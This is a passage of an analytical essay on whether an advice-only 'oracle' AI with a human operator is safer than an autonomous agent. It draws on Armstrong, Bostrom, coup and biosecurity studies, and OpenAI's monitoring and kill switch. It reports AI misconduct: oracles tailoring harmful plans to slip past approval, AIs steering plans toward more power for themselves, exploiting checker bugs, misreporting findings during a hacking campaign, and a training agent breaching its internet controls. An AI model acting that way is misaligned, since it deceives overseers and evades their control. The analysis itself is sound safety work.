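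There is some reason to expect k to be above 1. A plan that can include cheating suppliers can use every honest method and a few dishonest ones, so the best plan of this kind should earn at least as much as the best honest one. But only harmful plans that got past her count here, and disguising the harm reduces a plan's profit. A bribe that has to look like a consultant's fee costs more than a plain bribe and may work less well. Nobody knows what k is for real requests, and it presumably varies with how much the director asks for.

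The danger grows if the oracle accounts for how the operator will react. A harmful plan that she would reject earns the firm nothing, so the oracle gives it a low score and leaves it off the list. She then reads 910 plans, finds nothing to object to, and gradually comes to trust the oracle. One reader of Armstrong's post noticed that this pressure also works in her favor, because an oracle that expects people to reject outrageous plans has a reason to propose reasonable ones. Whether that is reassuring depends on how many plans people would accept and later regret.

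Armstrong had one more worry, which needs no deception at all. An oracle drawing up a plan considers everything its operator could use, and the most useful thing she has may be the oracle. Many of the best plans would therefore give it a larger part. It could recommend building a new AI with certain motives, or removing its own restrictions. In a milder version, it could favor plans that bring people back to it for advice at every step. Even if the AI wanted nothing for itself, Armstrong argued, its plans would still be tilted toward making use of it. At the kitchen firm the advice might be to let the AI change prices every hour, since the finance director can only do it once a week. That could be true, honestly explained and profitable. If she agrees, the firm has an autonomous agent, and she approved it. (Competition between firms pushes the same way.)

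Armstrong judged a tool AI "slightly safer than a free agent AI, but not by much". It is slightly safer because, as in his own example, some harmful plans work only if nobody objects along the way, and an oracle with an operator can't use those. He assumed a superintelligent AI, far better than people at planning and at predicting what they will accept. The advantage would be larger with an AI that often misjudges its operator, because more bad plans would reach her undisguised.

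### An oracle that doesn't care whether people agree

Readers of Armstrong's post objected that he had built the problem into his description. Asked how to make a sturdy bridge, an oracle might look for the plan that would produce the best bridge if people followed it, or for the answer that would lead to the best bridge once people had read it. Making the plan seductive helps only in the second search. One commenter wrote that a tool's only goal is to report correctly which plans would bring about the best result, not to bring it about. Scored that way, the plan that starts with Abdul may well rank first, but anybody reading the list could see what is wrong with it.

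This is a good reply to the argument about approval, and the Predictor in Bengio's Scientist AI follows the same idea, since its designers would never score it on what people do with its answers. But even if an oracle assumes the finance director will do as it says, its plan still needs the cooperation of the firm's bank, its suppliers and perhaps a regulator, so it may include a disguise aimed at them. She could at least see the disguise if the summary mentions it. The reply also doesn't answer Wentworth's argument, because a list scored without regard to approval can still be full of harmful plans, although they are easier to spot.

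Developers can fail to build such an oracle without meaning to, because rewarding a language model for answers people like amounts to choosing the second kind of search. Another commenter thought Armstrong had assumed an AI whose reasoning nobody can inspect, while Karnofsky had a transparent and less powerful one in mind. Both were reasonable guesses in 2012. Today's models are very capable and their reasoning is hard to inspect, which favors Armstrong on this point.

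### Chess, cancer and the Riemann hypothesis

Ngo objected that the argument from search seems to prove too much. Commenting on Raemon's dialogue, he proposed replacing "cure cancer" throughout with, in turn, beating a chess grandmaster, writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, solving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. The rest of the wording stays the same, yet the argument plainly fails for chess, because chess programs search through enormous numbers of plans and have never tried to seize power. Ngo was willing to grant that the argument works for taking over the galaxy, but he asked why it should also work for curing cancer.

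He suspected that people draw the line based on what humans are like. A human who cured cancer would need drive and long-term ambition, but humans evolved to compete with each other and are poorly suited to abstract thought, which is why chess programs beat them so easily. An AI might be much better than humans at science but still worse at gaining power. He accepted that this would stop being reassuring once an AI was capable enough to gain power easily, even if that was its weakest skill.

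Some commenters defended the argument even for chess. An unlimited optimizer told to beat a grandmaster might drug him, or might advise its operator to ask him how his trip to Madrid went, as a hint that his affair had been discovered. Ngo replied that everybody already agreed an unlimited optimizer would be dangerous, and that he was asking what some AI that people can build could do safely. Another commenter suggested that a task is safe to give an AI if it is easy enough or isolated enough from the real world. By this rule, a safe system could probably solve the Riemann hypothesis, though it is very hard, but probably could not start a billion-dollar company.

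On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, a conjecture made in 1859, concerns how closely the count of prime numbers follows its expected pattern. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, attributes the proof to "judicious and patient prompting" of an unreleased model.

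*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of the proof. The proof builds on an argument by Stepanov that settles a related problem about function fields, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's argument relies on multiplicity, roughly the number of times a function vanishes at the same point, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge was combining two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he steered Claude toward the matching setting for the real problem. Claude then went well beyond his guidance and proposed imitating multiplicity with a chain of operations called theta lifts. For a sum over the numbers up to X, it suggested a chain of length √X, which Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians.

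The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. Within a day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it on four grounds. Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several separately written checkers had accepted the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that a further check of all 175,187 files produced no errors.

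Hardly anybody understood the proof when they accepted it. According to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, which passed 250,000 pages and which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Rubinstein's guide, written with the help of three AIs, had reached 265 pages by November 22 and still rested on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove. An operator who approved a plan for the kitchen firm with so little understanding would have been reckless. The mathematicians weren't reckless, because persuasion has no effect on the checkers and a correct proof doesn't harm anyone.

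A form of selection for approval can happen even here, with the checking program in the operator's place. An AI rewarded for proofs that pass could look for a bug in the checker. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that people began to worry about this in 2026, as AIs got good at finding such bugs, though he hadn't seen an AI exploit one without being asked. He responded by writing a checker with its own formal proof of correctness, which was one of the checkers used on the Riemann proof.

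The result supports Ngo and the commenter with the rule about isolation. Solving one of the hardest problems people have ever posed need not involve seizing power, so difficulty alone doesn't make a plan dangerous. But the result is evidence more about the task than about the value of an operator. Claude was not strictly an oracle. *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (Snider, 2026) describes it as trustworthy enough to leave unsupervised on a computer for weeks. Alpöge supplied mathematical ideas, and nothing in his account suggests that he had to stop Claude from doing harm.

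The proof is also consistent with Yudkowsky's 2021 position. He told Ngo that an AI might well prove a theorem somewhat beyond human reach by combining many shallow patterns, without becoming dangerous in other ways. He said he would turn to that at once if one machine-readable proof could save the world, but he thought nothing so isolated would save it. Science requires guesses about the real world and experiments to test them, and people have to judge the answers because no program can.

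By 2026 he was more worried about what else the same methods could do. Mowshowitz quotes him calling the Riemann hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", because the methods should carry over to anything with a definite test, including building better AIs. Snider agrees that AIs will soon make similar leaps in AI research, but thinks it lucky that superhuman research arrived before broad autonomy in the real world, since people may now be able to use such AIs to work on safety. A commenter replied that this helps only if safety is about as hard as the Riemann hypothesis, and that it may be much harder. The losses at the 15 businesses that AIs ran earlier in 2026 are consistent with Snider's view, and with Ngo's guess that AIs would be better at science than at getting their way in the world. The comparison is rough, though, because the businesses used different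 models from the one behind the proof.

The finance director has no program that can check a whole plan the way Lean checked the proof. Somebody would first have to define exactly what "raise profits without harming anyone" means, and the program would have to verify how suppliers and customers will behave next year. She can still have parts of the plan checked, such as whether a delivery route is the shortest or whether the payment software meets its specification.

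Curing cancer can be divided in much the same way. A laboratory can test whether a molecule binds to its target, and clever wording can't change the result. Finding out whether the drug is safe takes years of trials on patients, and funding those trials and building the factory requires an ordinary business plan. Ngo's question about which side of the line cancer falls on may therefore have no single answer. An operator could ask an oracle for the molecule, have the laboratory test it, and leave people to plan the factory.

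## The view that an oracle with a human operator can be the more dangerous of the two

In the arguments so far, the operator has been a check on the AI, whether good or poor. Some writers think she can also be a source of danger, so that the pair may do more harm than the same AI would alone. For example, having a laboratory test a molecule the oracle suggests is no safeguard if the operator wants a poison, because the tests will help her confirm that it works.

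### The operator's own aims

In their 2012 paper on oracles, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom described human operators as error-prone, power-hungry and open to manipulation, and held that an oracle directed by its owners can wield as much power as one acting for itself. An error-prone or gullible operator is a weak check on the AI, but usually no worse than no check at all. An operator who wants power is more worrying, because she brings an aim that the AI may not have had.

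A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, gives an example of how weak a human check on an AI can be. Yudkowsky played an AI locked in a box and argued with five people who would each receive $10 if they kept him inside. Three let him out. Five games are little evidence, and little was at stake. The paper nevertheless concludes that oracles are "strictly safer than general AIs". That is hard to dispute when the threat is the AI, since an agent can argue with people just as an oracle can, and can also act directly, but it doesn't follow when the threat is the operator.

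The paper also argues that a safe oracle would be much easier to build than a safe autonomous AI. Communists, libertarians and neo-Nazis would each want an autonomous AI with their own values, but they would all want the same oracle, one that stays in its box and answers accurately. As the paper puts it, "the difference between Hitler and Gandhi is not relevant for safe OAI" (Oracle AI). An oracle that was perfectly safe in this sense would therefore answer Hitler as accurately as Gandhi.

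In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compared oracles with "sovereigns", AIs that act on their own to pursue possibly very long-term goals. *Superintelligence 15*, a guide written for an online reading group, summarizes his argument in chapter 10 that an oracle might be misused even if it works as intended. It is also less obvious than it seems which of the two is safer, partly because so much can depend on a single human. Bostrom reasoned that an oracle could give great power to a corrupt or unwise operator, whereas no operator can hijack a sovereign once it is running, and its designers might build in some protection against foolish use.

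Bostrom thought it was hard to determine whether oracles are more dangerous, and he counted it in the oracle's favor that developers can physically contain it. His argument also covers fewer agents than it first appears to. The kitchen equipment firm's agent takes instructions from its owner, so it is more like what Bostrom called a genie, an AI that carries out a command and then waits for the next one. An owner can give a genie a foolish or wicked command, and Bostrom thought genies protect against this no better than oracles do. To get the protection a sovereign offers, the firm would have to give up the power to redirect its AI, and nobody could then correct the AI's goals if they turned out to be wrong.

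One member of the reading group suggested finance as a present-day comparison. Automated trading systems, which act alone, had lost hundreds of millions of dollars in well-known failures. Human bankers who relied on ill-suited mathematical models of risk may have lost hundreds of billions in the financial crisis. A banker with a risk model is roughly like an operator with an oracle, and here the bankers with models did far more damage. But they presumably also controlled far more money, so we can't tell from the totals which arrangement is riskier per decision.

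One remedy for a power-hungry operator is to require several operators to agree, as with the launch of a nuclear weapon. Another member of the group asked how anyone would know that all the operators were honest. An AI capable of manipulating one of them might also use that person to manipulate the others. Still, the remedy seems worthwhile against ordinary misuse, where the AI isn't plotting and a dishonest finance director, for example, would have to find a dishonest colleague.

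### What the AI knows about the purpose

Clay Farris Naff, a science writer, imagined a narcissistic and aggressive man in charge of a superintelligent oracle. In a comment under *Superintelligence 15*, he concluded that the danger was a reason to give AI some autonomy, including "the ability to refuse a genocidal command". An oracle can also refuse by not answering, but it may lack the knowledge that it should.

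An agent that carries out a whole task can see its purpose more easily than an oracle that only answers separate questions about it. Suppose a finance director wants to hide her firm's losses from its bank. If she gives the whole job to an agent, it has to look at the true figures, write false ones and send them to the bank. The purpose is plain, and a well-aligned agent would stop. If she uses an oracle, she does these things herself and may only ask it how firms value unsold stock. Honest accountants ask the same question every day, and an oracle that refused them all would be useless to them.

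*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* suggests a common safety measure, which is to reset an oracle after each run so that it can't pursue long-term plans of its own. This lowers the risk from a misaligned AI. But it also raises the risk of misuse, because an oracle that forgets every question can't detect a pattern in them, unless somebody else keeps the records and reads them.

The agent's advantage isn't guaranteed either. An agent may work on one part of a large job without seeing the rest, much as an employee does. Seeing the whole job also helps only if the agent acts on what it sees. The agents in Bottleneck Labs' trial were well placed to know that their invoices were fake, but they sent them anyway.

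### What the human supplies

The finance director can sign a contract that binds the firm. She has a credit history, a key to the warehouse and a bank manager who has known her for ten years. An AI has none of these unless somebody provides them. The AI-run businesses that Andon Labs tested each started with a bank account and a debit card, and it isn't obvious how they could have got these on their own.

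People who already have access to something dangerous are a particular problem. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that insiders can bypass verification, authorization and monitoring, which makes safeguards in the AI itself less effective. The kitchen firm's finance director is an insider, so if she wants to steal from the firm, an oracle only has to supply the idea.

How much the operator adds depends on what the agent would have had without her. In the original comparison, the firm gives its agent full access to the accounts, so the agent can already make any payment she can. She adds only her legal standing, the trust other people place in her, and her physical presence, though robots or hired people could partly replace her presence.

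These contributions matter most for the largest harms, which have usually required many people. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes this argument about seizures of power. Anyone who wanted to take over a country has so far needed soldiers to obey orders and officials to keep the government running, and these people could refuse. Sufficiently advanced AI could replace them. The paper warns that political or military leaders could staff their institutions with AIs loyal only to them, and that the heads of an AI company could build AIs with secret loyalties that security tests don't detect. It also warns that a few people could get exclusive access to AI far better than any human at strategy, persuasion, cyberattacks and weapons development.

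A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much the need for helpers can matter. Suppose a plot needs 50 people, and each has a 5 percent chance of refusing and exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody does is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 percent. If AI replaces 45 of them, the chance is 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent. Each person is as obedient as before, but there are far fewer of them. (In reality people watch each other, so one refusal can set off many, and so can the absence of any.)

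This argument is about the danger of people, but it mostly counts against agents. A small group with an oracle still needs people to carry out its plan, however brilliant, and any of them may refuse, whereas agents can carry out the plan themselves. AIs that replace soldiers and officials have to be able to act, and so do AIs with secret loyalties if they are to be useful in a coup. An oracle could be enough only where the plotters mainly lack good advice, for example on how to win over the people they need.

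Plotters who rely on agents also have to trust them. They can't easily have people watch the agents, because they chose agents to avoid needing people. If the agents turn out to be misaligned, the plotters will have handed them an army. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to enforce rules against misuse, audit AIs for secret loyalties and share access to the most capable ones among several parties. An agent that reliably refused to join a coup would restore some of the protection that came from needing soldiers' consent.

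### Novices in the laboratory

The best measurements of how much AI advice helps a person do something dangerous come from biology. Software can't do laboratory work unless it controls the equipment, so for now a person usually has to do it. In this field, an oracle with a human operator is therefore a more plausible source of harm than an agent acting alone, and how dangerous they are together depends on how much the oracle's advice helps.

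*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience attempted tasks that together stood in for a hazardous procedure. About half, chosen at random, could use the internet and leading AIs whose safety classifiers had been switched off. The rest could use only the internet. In the group with AI, 5.2 percent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

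So few people finished that the trial could have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical one by about 1.4. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have slightly lowered that chance or more than doubled it. Participants with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

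Results are very different for tasks that involve no physical work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices written and computer-based problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts working without AI on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Yet the AIs often did better alone than with a novice using them. The novices were therefore often losing some of what the AI could do. This loss makes an oracle less useful to a well-meaning operator, but it also limits the harm a malicious one can do.

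The gap between the two studies suggests that practical skill is the main obstacle, and many people read the laboratory trial that way, but the AIs' advice was also at fault. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the AIs and found frequent wrong advice, even on steps that required no laboratory work. The 5.2 percent was measured with AIs from mid-2025. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so the figure is weaker evidence about them, and a new trial could find a larger effect.

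There is little evidence on newer models. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices had five hours to plan a hazardous procedure with either Reflection's own model, Beam, or a competitor's, Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model gave material help. But the trial was small, one participant's result was far from the rest, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. Small samples are common in this research. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares studies of this kind since 2023, lists two laboratory trials from 2025 with 8 and 10 participants.

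Novices are also the operators least able to use good advice. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* argues that lone actors remain limited by their expertise and by the physical work, while organized groups can pool skills and equipment to turn information into capability. States may gain relatively less because they already have experts, but even a modest gain by a state could matter more. A trial of novices therefore can't establish how dangerous an oracle would be with a skilled operator.

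A large effect on laboratory work also doesn't imply an equally large effect on the number of disasters. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold effect, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high. That is an informed guess, but it seems reasonable that the likelihood of an outbreak would rise by less than the effect on lab work, because most people who could cause one don't want to.

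### Whether the agent refuses more reliably

Bad operators can direct agents too, so the possibility of misuse doesn't by itself make the pair more dangerous. Let r be the chance that the AI refuses a harmful request, and e the chance that the harm comes about once the AI has agreed to help. The chance that a harmful request leads to harm is then

(1 − r) × e

An oracle and its operator may have a lower r than an autonomous agent, because the oracle has less information about the purpose of the task. They will often have a lower e too, because the operator has to do the work and may do it badly, as most of the novices did. The pair is more dangerous than the agent only if the lower r adds more danger than the lower e removes.

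Whether an oracle or an agent is more dangerous depends on the kind of AI. As an invented example, suppose people make 10,000 requests a year, ten of them with harmful intent, and every harm counts the same. An operator who gets an oracle's help succeeds in doing harm 40 percent of the time, and an agent that agrees to help succeeds 80 percent of the time. A well-aligned AI refuses five of the ten harmful requests as an oracle and nine as an agent. An obedient AI refuses none. A misaligned AI also refuses none, and it hides something harmful in its plans for ten of the honest requests. A careful operator and the checks around her miss one of those ten, while the checks on an agent miss five.

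| The same AI, used both ways | Harms per year from the pair | Harms per year from the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Well-aligned | 2 | 0.8 |
| Obedient | 4 | 8 |
| Misaligned | 5 | 13 |

If the AI is well aligned, the operator is the most dangerous part of the system, and removing her makes it safer. Bostrom's point about sovereigns and Naff's about genocidal commands both apply here. But the agent is safer only if it refuses harmful requests much more often than the oracle does. If it refused seven of the ten harmful requests instead of nine, it would cause 2.4 harms a year, and the oracle and its operator would be safer again.

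Some evidence suggests that oracles refuse too little. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty in getting information with possible harmful uses, despite the AIs' safeguards. The participants were answering test questions and meant no harm, so this isn't the rate at which an AI would help a terrorist. To find out whether agents refuse more often, researchers would have to give the same AI the same harmful projects as an oracle and as an agent, and count the refusals.

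An obedient agent is worse than an obedient oracle because it carries out instructions more competently and removes a person who might have objected. The owner of the kitchen firm may want to defraud the bank while the finance director doesn't. If he has to work through her, she can refuse, but an obedient agent would carry out the fraud. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn that many alignment techniques may make misuse easier. An AI that faithfully does what its user wants is aligned in one sense, but it will also obey a user who wants to do harm.

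If the AI is misaligned, the operator's own bad intentions are only part of the problem, and her review of the plans can again prevent some harm. How much it prevents depends on how many of the AI's hidden harms she spots. Even if she missed all ten, she and the oracle would cause 14 harms a year, about as many as the agent, so her involvement would make things neither much safer nor much more dangerous.

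The table leaves out the fact that people with harmful intent choose their tools, which matters a good deal for misuse. Someone refused by a well-aligned agent can try an oracle and do the work himself, or look for an obedient agent that somebody has sold or leaked. Refusals by one AI prevent harm only to the extent that the alternatives are worse or harder to get. The kitchen firm can require its finance director to use only a well-aligned agent at work, but it cannot control what she uses at home.

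## How much a human operator slows things down

An operator works at human speed, whether she is careful, careless or dishonest. In the formula R = n × h × s × D, her slowness lowers n, the number of plans carried out per year, and can also lower D, the damage from each bad plan.

Only the lower D makes a given amount of work safer. Suppose the kitchen equipment firm has 10,000 plans to carry out, and s and D are the same for the finance director as for an agent. The agent finishes in a year and the director in twenty, but the total harm is the same because each plan is equally dangerous in both cases. If the firm carries out only 500 plans, the harm falls, but a firm with an agent could also stop at 500.

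Spreading the plans out lets people learn from the early ones. Suppose the AI keeps recommending that the firm pay suppliers after 90 days, and the first supplier complains after a month. By then the director has carried out about 40 plans and the agent more than 800, so the agent has probably imposed the new terms on many more suppliers. If the repeated mistake is treated as one bad plan, the director's slower pace means a lower D in the formula.

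### The growing gap in speed

Each plan takes some machine time, M, for the AI to work it out, and some human time, H, for the director to read it, decide and carry it out. If she and the oracle take turns, a plan takes them M + H. The agent needs only M, assuming that its own payments and emails take no time. The pair is therefore slower by a factor of

(M + H) ÷ M = 1 + H/M

The figures below are invented. H is 30 minutes throughout, and the working day is eight hours.

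| Machine time M | Pair, per plan | Agent, per plan | Pair is slower by | Plans a day, pair | Plans a day, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 90 minutes | 60 minutes | 1.5 times | 5.3 | 8 |
| 10 minutes | 40 minutes | 10 minutes | 4 times | 12 | 48 |
| 1 minute | 31 minutes | 1 minute | 31 times | 15.5 | 480 |

The director works at the same pace in every row. By keeping her, the firm loses fewer than three plans a day with the slow AI and about 465 with the fast one, or more if the agent also works at night.

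The operator could save time by reading one answer while the oracle prepares the next. When M is 60 minutes, the pair would then finish a plan every hour, as often as the agent, because the oracle takes longer than she does. When M is 1 minute, she would still need half an hour per plan, and the pair would be 30 times slower than the agent instead of 31. A well-organized operator may therefore slow a firm down hardly at all while the AI is slow, but a great deal once it is fast.

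The table illustrates Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. Speeding up one part of a process helps less and less, because the parts that stay slow take up more of the total time. When M falls from 60 minutes to 1, the agent becomes 60 times faster, but the pair becomes only 2.9 times faster. Even with an instant AI, the pair would be only 3 times faster than at the start, because the director would still need 30 of the original 90 minutes.

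In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen applies Amdahl's law to AIs that only advise people. His example is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell shares in fractions of a second. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, better software can at most double the speed, a limit he calls a crippling disadvantage. He adds that the gain from replacing the human grows as the AI improves. Eventually a firm may prefer an AI that is worse than the overseer in many respects but faster.

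The firm could also keep the director and ask her to read less. If she reads only one answer in ten, her time averages 3 minutes per plan, and with M at 1 minute the average plan takes 4 minutes instead of 31. But if a person has to type the other nine answers into the bank's website, that takes time too. The average is 4 minutes only if the AI carries out those answers itself, which makes it an agent with spot checks.

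Those spot checks also stop far fewer harmful plans. In the earlier example, one harmful plan in ten got past the careful director, and five in ten got past the checks on the agent. If she reads a tenth of the plans, an average of 4.6 harmful plans in ten get through. The firm also carries out almost eight times as many plans a day, so about 36 times as many harmful ones get through as when she read every plan.

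Choosing the tenth answer by risk would be better than choosing it at random. OpenAI does something similar with its own staff, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Employees who use its programming assistant, Codex, must generally also use Auto-Review, which picks out actions that look risky and hands them back to the employee. This saves most of the time people would spend checking actions, provided the software can tell which ones are risky.

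### Harm that leaves time to step in

Suppose a plan calls for the firm to pay 400 suppliers $1,000 each, using new bank details that turn out to be a fraudster's. An agent sends all 400 payments within a minute, while the director sends 20 an hour. After three hours, a supplier calls to ask where its money is, and she stops, having lost $60,000 rather than the $400,000 the agent lost.

If the supplier calls after a week, the operator has lost $400,000 too, because 400 payments take her only 20 hours. Her slowness lowers D only if a warning arrives before she finishes, so its benefit depends on how quickly someone notices the harm as well as on how slowly she types.

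On August 1, 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, began sending millions of unintended orders to the stock market. The harm was visible almost at once, and the firm lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. If the losses built up evenly, a halt after five minutes would have prevented nearly nine-tenths of them.

A person approving one order every ten seconds would have approved 270 in those 45 minutes, and the loss would have been tiny. But a firm that traded at that pace could not have competed. Gwern finds the disaster unsurprising because no firm of this kind can involve many people in its trading and stay profitable, so when something goes wrong, the staff may struggle to find the problem before the losses mount.

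Slowness protects best against harm that builds up gradually and can be reversed. If the firm starts paying a small supplier after 90 days instead of 30, the supplier's cash runs down over weeks. The supplier's owner will probably call before going bankrupt, and the firm can then return to 30 days and pay what it owes. The director can also correct a wrong price the next morning and refund the customers.

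The delay helps much less when the harm comes from a single irreversible step. The director may take a week to sign a contract that sells the firm's warehouse, but once she signs, the firm has lost it. The week gives her, or the firm's lawyer, time to object, which makes the plan less likely to get through (a lower s) but does not change D. A firm could get the same delay by making its agent wait seven days before signing anything. Yudkowsky's DNA sequence is a more extreme case, because retyping it into an email delays the laboratory by only a few minutes and does not change the molecule.

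Harm that appears years later is just as hard to limit by slowing decisions down. If the AI recommends a new blade coating that makes people ill after ten years, the firm will sell coated blades for a decade before anyone notices, whether the decision took one minute or thirty. Slowness would help only if the firm introduced the coating over several decades, which is far longer than any human operator would take.

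A misaligned AI would have reason to prefer plans that are hard to interrupt. Armstrong argued that an oracle looking for plans that succeed will drop the ones people would interrupt, and a plan that does its damage slowly and visibly is easy to interrupt. The operator's slowness is therefore most reliable against honest mistakes, because nobody has selected them for being hard to stop. If a capable AI is working around the operator, her slowness may protect her only when the AI misjudges something.

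### Operators who mean harm

An operator's slowness limits her even if she has no good values. If she is a fraudster, a lower n is a plain gain, because she commits fewer frauds and nobody else loses anything. For the kitchen firm, by contrast, fewer price changes may cost money.

Hackers who used an AI agent in 2025 largely avoided the delays that a human operator causes. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group, which the company believes was sponsored by the Chinese state, used Anthropic's AI, Claude, against roughly 30 organizations and broke into a handful. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, and Anthropic estimates that people had to intervene at perhaps four to six critical points in each campaign. At the busiest times Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second, which is faster than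 human hackers could work.

The investigation also provides real values for M and H. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then reviewed the results for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours, and the review took five to twenty minutes. If the shortest reviews followed the shortest stretches of work and the longest followed the longest, review added only about 3 to 6 percent to the time Claude took.

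These figures are low because the hackers were supervising an agent. They read its findings and approved the next stage, whereas people with an oracle would have had to carry out the attacks themselves. As a crude estimate, if people supplied 10 to 20 percent of the effort for 30 targets, the same people working by hand would have managed three to six. An oracle's advice would have made them more efficient, but they would have worked far more slowly than Claude did. Most of the targets would probably still have been spared.

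Claude's own errors slowed the hackers too. It sometimes claimed to have found login details that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the hackers had to check what it told them. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but it shrinks as AIs become more reliable. A faster AI would also give attackers more reason to skip the remaining reviews. If Claude had needed one minute instead of four hours, a ten-minute review would have taken most of the total time.

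None of the people directing the operation wanted to stop it, so Anthropic had to do that from outside. It spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banning accounts as it found them.

### Stopping an agent without an operator in every step

If slowness protects people by giving them time to act, there are ways to get that time without a human operator. The kitchen firm's bank could limit an agent to 20 payments an hour. In the example of the fraudulent bank details, the agent would then lose $60,000 by the time the supplier called, the same amount as the director.

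A speed limit can also be more selective than a human operator, who delays everything, harmless or not. The firm could let the agent compare suppliers and draft letters at full speed and delay only its payments. However, someone in a hurry can raise the limit in a few seconds but can't make the director type ten times as fast.

Another approach is to let the agent run at full speed but make sure people can stop it quickly. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes the company's measures for controlling its models from training to release, including a central system for stopping the models it uses in research. OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that this system halts a model's output "within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene". According to 日本時事新聞, the system works even if researchers haven't built a stop function into their own programs, and OpenAI is trying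 to reduce the delay to zero.

OpenAI could not replace its autonomous AI agents with human operators. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's models take huge numbers of actions during training without a person looking at each one, and that the company once set 10,000 agents to work on a single mathematics problem.

However, the 35 seconds begin only when a person or program has decided to stop the model. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an incident two months earlier that shows how long that can take. On September 20, an OpenAI agent in training found a gap in the controls meant to keep it off the internet and began sending questions to an outside chatbot. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically but didn't,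 and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

At one plan a minute, the kitchen firm's agent would carry out about 160 plans in that time, and the director and her oracle would carry out five. If the employee who acknowledged the alert had immediately ordered a halt that took 35 seconds, the agent would have carried out only about 16. Nearly all of the remaining delay is the time it took to notice the problem. If AI became ten times faster and the alert took just as long, the agent would again carry out about 160 plans before it was halted.

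OpenAI had set out rules for this stage in August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and they are expected to pause the work if they can't. So even when everything goes to plan, an agent may run for an hour before the 35 seconds begin.

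Monitoring is still far less of a burden than an operator. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used by the work it covers. If the AI takes one minute per plan, involving the director makes each plan take 31 times as long. Extra computing power and delay are different kinds of burden, but few firms would hesitate to choose monitoring.

The firm would lose a person who routinely sees each step. OpenAI's monitoring looks for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior and attempts to defeat safeguards. Paying a supplier after 90 days is none of these. A director who knows the supplier might see the problem, but somebody would have to set up an automated monitor to look for such things. However, the monitor examines every action equally closely at any hour, while the director's attention varies.

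A human operator also delays action while people are unsure. If the director finds a payment odd and spends the afternoon making calls, the payment isn't made in the meantime. An agent can keep acting during an investigation until somebody stops it. OpenAI's rules recover part of this advantage by requiring staff to pause the work unless they can rule out a problem. The central system also stops the models' output if the system itself fails.

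A halt also has limited reach. OpenAI's system covers research on the company's own computers. Stan cites experts who doubt that a switch is enough for models already in wide use, because they run in data centers around the world, some of which the developer may not control. The kitchen firm can cancel the agent's passwords without switching off the model, but that won't reverse a payment or undo the leak of a customer list.

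In the case of the fraudulent bank details, an instant halt would have been useless because the agent had sent all 400 payments three hours before anyone called. The firm would also have needed the speed limit and somebody to answer the phone. With these measures, an agent could be about as safe as the slow director against harm that builds up gradually, with much less delay, because only the payments would have to wait.

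## Whether the operator's own values stop harmful plans

Slowness gives an operator time to object to a plan, but she will object only if something about the plan seems wrong to her. Her values prevent harm only if she understands what the plan does, disapproves of it, and can stop it by refusing. Her refusal won't stop it if her employer gives the job to somebody else.

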